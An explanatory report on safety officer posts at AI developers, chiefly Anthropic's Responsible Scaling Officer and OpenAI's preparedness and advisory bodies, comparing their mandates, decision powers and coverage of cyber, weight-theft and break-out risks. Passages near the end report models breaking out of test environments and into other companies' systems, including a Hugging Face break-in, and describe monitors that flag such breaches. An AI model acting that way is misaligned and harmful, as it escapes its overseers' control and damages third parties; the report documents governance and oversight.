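# Safety officers in AI companies: their mandates, powers and accountability

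## Who counts as a safety officer in an AI company?

Safety officers in AI companies are named people whose written duties include managing severe risks from the company's models. Hardly any have that title. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the post is called Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it is called Head of Preparedness. Other developers give the work to a committee or to executives they identify only by rank. The oldest of these posts dates from 2023.

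In an AI company, the post comparable to a laboratory safety officer deals mainly with harm that a model could do outside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, among other dangers, models that could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and AI systems that could sabotage institutions relying on them. In a chemistry laboratory, the safety officer prevents accidents to staff, for example by inspecting fume hoods, deciding how to store solvents and finding out why somebody got burned.

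The biosafety officer, who has to keep pathogens from getting out, is a closer comparison. When Anthropic announced its first policy in 2023, it said it had loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The comparison is limited because a laboratory never intends to release a pathogen, whereas an AI company makes money by giving the public access to its models. Much of an AI safety officer's work therefore concerns the decision to release a model.

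### The vocabulary of the job

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though laws set their own thresholds of computing power and revenue for who qualifies. Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If a company has a safety officer post, its framework is the natural place to look for it.

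Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters and monitoring built around the company's own service. A risk owner is the manager who runs the activity that creates a risk and must keep that risk within limits. Risk owners are easily confused with safety officers. A manager who launches a product owns the risk of the launch, even if the company has appointed a safety officer.

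### Three lines, and where the officer stands

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk according to the three lines model, whose current version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line consists of risk owners. The second consists of people who monitor the risk owners, lend them expertise and challenge their judgement. The third consists of internal auditors, who check the work of the first two lines and answer to the board, which keeps them independent of management.

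Suppose the head of a product team wants to release a new model in two weeks. As risk owner, this manager must make sure that the model refuses to help with weapons, that the filters work, and that the remaining risk is within the company's limits. A safety team with no stake in the launch date reviews the evidence. It notices, say, that the testers tried dangerous requests only in English, and asks for more tests. The product team runs them, the safety team gives its opinion, and an executive decides. Some months later, an internal auditor checks whether the process worked, including whether the tests took place when the policy required them and whether anyone answered the safety team's objection. The auditor does not reassess whether the model was safe enough.

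In this scheme a safety officer belongs in the second line, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) fits there badly. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026, the RSO and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. The RSO therefore helps to make a decision that a second-line officer would challenge. The RSO also oversees how the company carries out the policy and is one of the people to whom staff can report breaches.

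Anthropic has also chosen its officers from among the people who build the models. In October 2024 it announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its chief technology officer, as RSO. A founder who understands the research and shares in the decision may get a hearing that an outside compliance manager would not. But a chief science officer who approves models is partly reviewing their own work, which the three lines are meant to prevent. Anthropic's policy contains two partial remedies. Reports of a breach that concern the RSO must go to at least one board member, and about once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures.

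OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the textbook, since its safety advisers do not make the final decision. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The advisers are still company employees, though, and OpenAI did not identify them when it revised its framework in April 2025, as the newsletter Obsolete pointed out at the time.

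### Officers, advisers, security chiefs and directors

This section distinguishes four kinds of actor because they hold different powers and answer to different people. News reports tend to group together everyone with "safety" in their job title or their committee's name.

A named officer, like Anthropic's RSO, is one person with a written mandate, so outsiders know whom to ask if the work goes wrong. In an internal advisory group, such as the SAG, several staff members make the same sort of judgement together. The group can draw on more expertise than any individual has, but no single member has to answer for its advice.

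The security chief, usually the chief information security officer (CISO), protects the company's own systems and data from attack. Both this job and the safety officer's concern the model weights, but the security chief is responsible for stopping intruders from copying them, while the safety officer deals with harmful uses of the model that involve no break-in, such as a paying customer planning an attack on a waterworks. Companies have kept the two jobs separate but brought their holders together. When OpenAI set up a board-level safety committee in May 2024, its original members, as listed by Obsolete, included Aleksander Mądry, then in charge of preparedness, and Matt Knight, the head of security. Anthropic (2026) describes a separate body for its security programmes, an Executive Risk Council, in plans that it first published in October 2024.

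Board committees, whose members are directors, rank above all these people. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee originally included Altman and several other executives. By September 2024 Altman had left, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, had become chair. The committee is now part of the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI's business, and Stokel-Walker reports that it has explicit authority to halt a release. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside the board, elects a majority of the directors and receives regular briefings on the company's risk reports.

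In the strict sense, only the named officer is a safety officer, but the job title can be a poor guide to who does the work. Saachi Jain is OpenAI's head of safety. In August 2026 a company spokesperson said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, but the statement did not list any duties (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Two months later, in an interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Jain explained to the *Wall Street Journal* why OpenAI had scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain is a safety officer judged by the work, but these public statements don't include a written mandate against which anyone could measure Jain's performance.

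### Where the posts came from

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was the first framework of its kind from any company and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The original policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Such a commitment requires someone to judge whether a model has reached the next level and whether the safeguards suffice. The policy also committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped the pause commitment but kept the position.

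OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in the autumn of 2023, led by Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Preparedness Framework followed in December. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning, without a public announcement, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over. By April 2025 Candela had left the post to work on healthcare applications as a self-described intern. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had divided the preparedness work among several teams.

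Eight months later OpenAI decided it wanted a single head again. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, reported that the advertisement offered $555,000 a year plus equity for what Altman called "a stressful job". On 3 February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would fill it. Scandinaro came from an AI safety team at Anthropic, according to Tang (2026) in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that Scandinaro had spent less than a year at Anthropic and, before that, nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, working on synthetic data for the Gemini models.

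Altman promised that Scandinaro would lead OpenAI's efforts against "severe risks" and help make changes across the company. The timing of his hiring appears deliberate, since Altman said the company would soon be working with "extremely powerful models". OpenAI had also just disclosed that a new coding model had received a "high" risk rating for cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

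### Who holds the posts in December 2026

Few of the names are certain. Kolter's is the best documented, because Stokel-Walker describes Kolter as chair of OpenAI's committee in an article dated 19 November 2026. A Reuters report on Anthropic's late-October stock-market filing, carried in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, lists the members of the company's board committee.

It is unclear whether Kaplan and Scandinaro still hold their posts. Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain the position of RSO but does not name the holder. Kaplan was still chief science officer in February 2026 and defended the rewritten policy in the press, but no public source from November or December confirms that Kaplan is still RSO. OpenAI reorganised its preparedness work in July 2026. It denies having disbanded the team, but its statement to Constantin names Jain and not Scandinaro.

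| Company | Post or body | Holder | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan; not confirmed for late 2026 | Anthropic, October 2024 |
| Anthropic | Board safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | The Standard, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Head of Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro; not confirmed since the July reorganisation | Tang, February 2026 |
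| OpenAI | Head of safety | Saachi Jain | thezvi, October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Sandhini Agarwal as chair in 2025; the chair rotates after one year | Obsolete, April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter as chair | Stokel-Walker, November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, among them an AGI Safety Council | Committees; no single officer | Company framework, 2025 |
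| Meta | A "leadership team" that approves releases | Nobody named | Company framework, 2025 |
| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named | Company framework, 2025 |
| Amazon | Senior leadership, including the chief security officer | Titles only | Company framework, 2025 |
| xAI | Risk owners for separate areas of risk | Nobody named | Company framework, 2025 |

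The last five rows are based on frameworks from 2025, and any of these companies may have changed its arrangements since. SpaceX now owns xAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions.

The companies in those rows differ both in whether they publish a name and in whom they make responsible. Google DeepMind has standing councils, which resemble OpenAI's SAG, review its response plans. Meta and Microsoft leave the decision to senior executives, so the people who approve a release may also be the ones who want it. Amazon includes its security chief in the group that receives the most worrying test results, which combines two jobs that OpenAI and Anthropic keep further apart. xAI's framework provides for risk owners, who are the first line in the three lines model. Having a risk owner for cyber attacks or biological weapons is a real improvement on having nobody, but a company that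 stops there has not appointed anyone to challenge how the owners handle their risks.

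## What do companies' own documents tell the officer to do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the steps a model goes through from testing to release. Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) six written duties, but OpenAI's published process gives its Head of Preparedness almost no role.

### The RSO's six duties

Anthropic defines the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as a "designated member of staff" responsible for implementing the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, gives the RSO six duties, and the company states that the list is not exhaustive.

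The strongest of the RSO's listed duties is approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of Anthropic's risk assessments. Because this includes development, the duty can begin long before a model has customers, for instance when researchers want to let a new model run experiments inside the company without supervision. Anthropic does not define which decisions are "relevant".

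The RSO also has no fixed test to apply. Before the February 2026 rewrite, part of the job was to check whether the safeguards required for a model's capability level were in place. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models. It wants an argument about how much risk remains, and the RSO has to judge whether the benefits justify that risk.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. In all other situations, Anthropic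 may pause but has not promised to.

The RSO's role in contracts is weaker, limited to reviewing major ones, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. For example, a cloud company that sells access to Claude might want to run its own filters in place of Anthropic's, and someone should notice that before anyone signs the contract. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if the RSO finds a conflict. Presumably the RSO could refuse to approve the deployment itself, though a signed contract would make that expensive.

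The RSO also oversees how the company carries out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". This wording leaves it unclear whether the RSO can assign staff and computing power or only watch how others assign them. That matters because the work is expensive and, as Anthropic concedes, can conflict with its commercial priorities. For its most capable models, for example, the company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. An RSO without a budget would have to persuade somebody else to pay for this.

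The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, which the board must approve, and receives and addresses staff reports of possible breaches.

The remaining duty is "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". This may matter as much as the power to approve, because so much in the policy depends on phrases like "strong argument" and "significantly more capable". For example, Anthropic reported in its review of the policy's first year that it had replaced some placeholder tests of a model's autonomy with better ones, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to amend the policy first. The company judged the risk minimal and clarified the passage in the next version.

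A harder case arose in 2026, when Anthropic had to settle whether its threshold for automated research would count as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stayed level. In version 3.4 of its policy, it answered no. An amendment like that needs the board's approval, but an RSO who reached the same answer by interpreting the existing text would not need it.

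### One Risk Report, from draft to decision

Anthropic sets out the RSO's power of approval in most detail in its procedure for Risk Reports. It publishes a report every three to six months to describe the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. Each report covers all of the company's public models, and any internal models that pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports did. The information must be complete as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

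Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. They describe how a model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence on what it can do, and the safeguards in place. They then analyse how much risk remains and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Anthropic asks staff to check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and it usually consults trusted outsiders as well. The policy allows the company to improve the report in response but does not require it to. The chief executive and the RSO receive the internal criticism along with the report, so they should see staff objections even if the company does not act on them.

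These two then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination" on the assessment and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). They must include their decisions and the internal criticism, so directors can see objections that management overruled, though normally only after the decision.

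Outside review comes later still, and Anthropic does not always have to arrange it. It must do so if the LTBT asks, or if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company says it will try to move this review ahead of the board's.

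Anthropic can release a model between Risk Reports. When it releases one that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The policy does not require the drafting, criticism, joint approval and notice steps for these shorter analyses. The RSO's authority over a release between Risk Reports therefore rests on the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions. The next Risk Report must discuss whether internal deployments that no report has yet reviewed still appear reasonable.

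### When the board and the Trust must approve

The board and the LTBT must themselves approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other companies' models already create. Suppose Anthropic found that a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent and that its filters failed too often. The model would be too dangerous to release on its own, but if a competitor already sold a model with the same ability and worse filters, Anthropic might argue that its release would add little danger.

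Such an argument can be correct, but every company in the race could use it to justify following the others. Anthropic therefore requires more of a report that relies on both this argument and a finding that the risk from the industry as a whole is high. The report must compare competitors' models and safeguards with Anthropic's own, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and set out any benefits of continuing. It must also describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the LTBT must then both give "explicit approval", so either can block the report.

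Anthropic does not specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a major role. Since the RSO makes the judgement calls on interpretation, the RSO presumably decides whether approval by the RSO and the chief executive is enough. Anthropic's rule on redactions avoids this problem by letting any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT declare that a public report leaves out too much. With the same rule for marginal risk, the board could take over a decision that management preferred to keep.

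### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

Anthropic gives the final determination to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) but has published no rule for what happens if they disagree. The text could be read as giving each of them a veto, since both receive the report for "final review and approval" and the RSO's listed duties include approving decisions. It could also be read as letting the chief executive prevail, because chief executives direct staff, including the RSO.

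The veto fits the wording better, but it may be fragile. The policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO, how long the RSO serves or to whom the RSO reports. A chief executive with the power to replace the RSO could use it to end a disagreement. Replacing a co-founder such as Jared Kaplan would be harder than replacing a hired manager.

A deadlock might also stay within management. The chief executive and the RSO must inform the board and the LTBT once they have approved a report, but the RSO has no written duty to tell the board about a disagreement that prevents approval. The trustees might still hear of it, because Anthropic briefs them regularly on its risk analyses. An employee who believed that the company was breaking the policy could also file a report.

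### OpenAI's chain of advice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides what to advise.

The evidence begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance that suggests a model may have reached one of two dangerous levels of ability. A model at the "High" level would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

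The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model is below a threshold or has crossed one. If there isn't enough evidence to decide, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts who try to draw out dangerous behaviour, or laboratory studies by an outside organisation.

A model that crosses a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which matches each plausible route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is a reasonable wish for a business, but it asks the advisers to weigh the disruption their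 advice would cause before the chief executive does.

The SAG has final or near-final say on a few matters. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how each severe harm could happen. When it is unclear whether the framework covers an AI model, the SAG makes the final decision. This matters because a model outside the framework never reaches the later steps.

On release, though, the SAG only advises. The chief executive, or a person they designate, is responsible for "making all final decisions", including accepting any remaining risk. This person can reject the group's recommendation or act without its participation. OpenAI states explicitly that the SAG cannot "filibuster", or hold up a release by withholding its opinion. The same leadership chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. It also appoints the members for one-year terms, so it can remove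 a troublesome adviser by not reappointing them.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all this. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes it as an independent committee that would oversee critical safety measures in both development and deployment. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and require reports from management, but it is the board that "may reverse a decision" or order a different course "where necessary". Stokel-Walker reports that the committee can halt a release, but the framework does not mention that authority or require the committee to see a decision before the model is released.

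OpenAI also treats marginal risk differently from Anthropic. When another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it concludes that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's. These conditions restrict OpenAI more than Anthropic's extra reporting restricts Anthropic. But Anthropic needs the consent of its board and the LTBT, whereas OpenAI does not need a board vote.

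### The missing Head of Preparedness

OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates, governs and discloses risks when it announced the current framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework itself does not mention a Head of Preparedness, because OpenAI had no such head at the time. Under the framework, the SAG oversees the work "in partnership with the safety organization leader", who has no other listed duty.

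The title "Head of Preparedness" does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The Head of Preparedness may propose updates to the document, as may the SAG, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates are necessary.

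These two frameworks give the post only one explicit power, which is to suggest changes to one of them. The actual job must be larger, since somebody has to organise the tests and threat models the SAG relies on. But OpenAI attributes the tests to "our team" and does not say who compiles the Capabilities Report.

This gap left OpenAI free to make the disputed changes to its preparedness team that Constantin reported in August. If the framework made a named post responsible for the evidence, OpenAI would have to amend the framework before moving the work elsewhere.

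OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns responsibility for risk management to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union, and gives the Irish company's directors oversight for EU purposes. The section that allocates this responsibility names no individual. For details of how OpenAI decides on deployment, the framework refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework*.

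### Astra and the unfinished rewrite

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* appears to be the latest published. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The company wrote in the framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models reached the Critical level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August it promised to "evolve" the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) linked the rewrite to Astra and to the recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which other OpenAI models had taken part. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to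 Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first for any model.

At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The post presented the company's initial guidelines and said that a framework to codify them was in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also a web post, described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The old thresholds remained in use, and the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* rates both models Critical for cybersecurity under them.

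Outsiders cannot tell from the August announcement whether OpenAI followed its written procedure. The company wrote that test results and expert assessments "led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. Under the framework, the SAG reviews such evidence and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the announcement does not mention the SAG, the chief executive or the Head of Preparedness.

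If a model has Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a commitment to pause and reported that OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety before.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many activities involving Astra also remained paused, but those that met the stricter security rules could continue.

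Whether this amounted to a halt depends on two questions of interpretation: whether the duty applies to a model that only "may" be Critical, and whether the new security rules were the standards the framework required. Anthropic's RSO has a written duty to settle such questions. OpenAI's framework assigns that task to no one, except that the SAG has the final say on which models the framework covers.

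OpenAI has given its working teams a clear instruction on when to pause work. Automated monitors now watch training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. When they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". The rule sets a trigger, a deadline and a default in favour of stopping, which is more than either company has written down for its senior safety staff. However, it applies only to a single activity and does not cover whether OpenAI should release a model.

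### Seven companies compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covered three early safety policies. All three expressed only an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic and OpenAI have since become much more specific. The table compares their mandates with those in the 2025 frameworks of five other developers. Text in quotation marks is Anthropic's or OpenAI's own wording, and the last five rows are paraphrased.

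| Company | Post or body | What it does | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | "Approving" development and deployment decisions, "reviewing" contracts, "overseeing" implementation | Decides on Risk Reports together with the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Board and LTBT | Give "explicit approval" when marginal risk plays a major role | Can block in that case; otherwise informed afterwards |
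| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | "Providing recommendations" on releases | Advises the chief executive |
| OpenAI | Head of Preparedness | May propose updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* | Suggests |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or designated person | "Making all final decisions" | Decides |
| OpenAI | Board | "May reverse a decision" | Can overrule the chief executive |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Review response plans | Reviews |
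| Microsoft | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Decide on releases | Decides |
| Meta | Leadership team | Approves releases | Decides |
| Amazon | Senior leadership, including the chief security officer | Receives the most worrying test results | Receives evidence |
| xAI | Risk owners | Look after separate areas of risk | Manages the risk |

Only Anthropic gives a single post, created for safety, a share in the final decision. At other companies, the decision-makers are mostly senior executives with other responsibilities. At OpenAI, the decision-maker can change from one release to the next, because the chief executive may designate somebody else. OpenAI's framework does not require that person to know anything about safety or to be independent of the team that built the model.

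## Does the mandate cover cyber, physical and operational risk?

A safety officer's powers apply only to the risks within the officer's mandate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), for example, has clear written authority over the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic deals with cyberattacks in a separate document, which may not fall under the RSO. OpenAI's safety advisers do assess cyberattacks. Neither company has published a full list of who is responsible for each risk, so outsiders have to compile one from policies, legal documents and system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

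### Three dangers called cyber risk

"Cyber risk" can mean the risk that people will use a model to attack others' computer systems. A criminal gang might ask a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write a program that exploits it. Nobody has to break into the AI company for this to happen. The company's main defences are filters, bans on abusive accounts and limits on who may use its strongest models.

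The term can also refer to theft of the model weights by an intruder or a disloyal employee. To prevent this, the company encrypts the weights, restricts access to them and requires several people to approve any use.

A third danger is that the model itself enters systems its developers never meant it to reach. For example, a model given a hacking exercise on a closed practice network might find a way out and attack a real company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists news reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Defences against criminal customers and thieves may not prevent such a break-out, because it requires neither.

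The risks of theft and misuse are connected, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two products have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and only vetted users get direct access to it. A thief who copied the weights would have the model without either set of safeguards, so preventing misuse depends on preventing theft.

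### Attacks with a model's help

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 sorts severe risks into four groups: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control over a model. It divides cyber offence into three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources, or assists with known methods of attack. A Tier 2 model lets small organisations do much more, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help or, given only a goal, devise and carry out new kinds of attack.

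OpenAI does not assign these tiers to an officer. But it also tracks cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and the chief executive decides. In August 2026 the research leader for cybersecurity reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Responsibility for this risk is therefore fairly easy to trace, although the Head of Preparedness has no stated part in it.

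Whether the mandate covers cyber risk is harder to trace at Anthropic. Anthropic lists four thresholds in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks by a model's users. In an overview of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic (2026) places cybersecurity among the "other domains" it studies and assesses.

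The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations among the capabilities that the company thought needed investigation and might require stronger safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite removed that list. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the companies' announcements of the changes, and found no mention of the removal.

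Despite this omission, Anthropic counts offensive cyber operations among four catastrophic risks in a proposal for legislation. It says it keeps the RSP short to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other legal requirements in separate documents.

The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which Anthropic announced in December 2025, shortly before California's law on frontier AI took effect. It describes how the company assesses and limits cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, and includes capability tiers for these risks. It also covers protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. By July 2026 Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation among the framework's subjects. The FCF therefore fills the gap in what the company assesses.

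It still does not make clear who is responsible. The announcement names no officer, and neither do the descriptions of the FCF in Anthropic's overview and its September system card. The system card does identify Anthropic Ireland as the legal entity that provides the models in the European Economic Area, but a company cannot be questioned about a judgement in the way a person can.

The RSP is unclear about whether the RSO is responsible for the FCF. It lets the RSO approve decisions "based on our risk assessments", which could be read broadly to include assessments of cyber risk. A narrower reading is that the RSO is responsible only for implementing "this policy", which has no cyber threshold and leaves statutory requirements to other documents. The broad reading makes more practical sense, because a company can't realistically release only the part of a model that its officer has approved,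 but outsiders could not hold the RSO to that reading.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and reported the model's cyber tests in a separate chapter from its RSP evaluations. The tests showed the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic chose filters with a wide safety margin, accepting that they would block some harmless requests, but it allowed every user to search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Somebody had to weigh the benefits against the danger, much as the RSO does for biological weapons, but in its summary Anthropic attributes the decisions only to "we".

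The FCF's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, gives a hint about how the two documents fit together. It lists three revisions. The June and July 2026 revisions partly brought the FCF into line with changes to the RSP, which the RSO helps to propose. The March revision changed the tiers for all four risk groups, including cyber offence. Since the RSP has no cyber threshold, somebody must have set the new cyber tiers outside it. Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the FCF, so readers cannot check whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

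Changes in governance are hard to follow across the industry. In revisions that companies had explained in some form, Zhu classed 64% of material changes as silent, meaning that the explanation did not fully identify them. The share was highest for governance commitments, at 78%, and lowest of the nine categories for the scope of testing, at 46%. These figures depend on many fine judgements about wording, which Zhu made with help from a Claude model. Still, they suggest that readers are more likely to learn that a company has stopped testing for something than that it has changed who is responsible.

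### Stolen weights

This risk falls most clearly within the mandate of the chief information security officer (CISO), whose core job is to protect the company's systems and data. OpenAI runs its security programme separately from the assessment of its models. The programme follows international information-security standards and protects model weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed access logs and approval by more than one person. OpenAI also screens staff and contractors and watches for unusual activity. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the CISO and the Head of Preparedness are separate posts.

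A safety officer still has to take an interest in the theft of model weights, because the harm depends on what the model can do. A model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent needs much stronger protection than one that can barely write a working program, which is worth protecting for commercial reasons. It makes sense for the safety officer to judge how bad a theft would be, and therefore how much protection the weights need, while the CISO provides the protection and reports honestly on whether it works.

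Anthropic's RSP follows this division without spelling it out. It recommends that developers whose models can help with known chemical or biological weapons take precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could replace rare weapons experts or automate research, it recommends roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level should be able to withstand most routine operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. However, its Risk Reports must describe its security measures and how well they work, so the RSO and the chief executive have to judge the security team's work.

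A safety policy can set the limits of a security programme. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning highly skilled disloyal employees, from the attackers that the security standard for its models at the time had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal the weights and that the larger danger from weapons-related models was a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the filters for many users. A CISO alone would have had little basis for this judgement about how catastrophes happen, but would know best how many employees could carry out such a theft.

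Some of the detail has since moved out of the RSP, the RSO's document. Until the February 2026 rewrite, the RSP committed Anthropic to developing plans for security audits that would independently check its threat analysis, sample whether controls worked, and include break-in tests by leading experts. Anthropic also planned to share the findings with management. Zhu traces this commitment to a shorter passage in the FCF, under which Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has outsiders review them. The work may well continue as before, but the company has named no officer responsible for the FCF.

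### Models that break out

When a model breaks out of its enclosure, both the safety officer and the CISO have a reason to lead the response. The security team should repair the weakness in the enclosure, and the people who assess models need to find out why the model exploited it. If the company repairs only the enclosure, the model will still tend to exploit other weaknesses.

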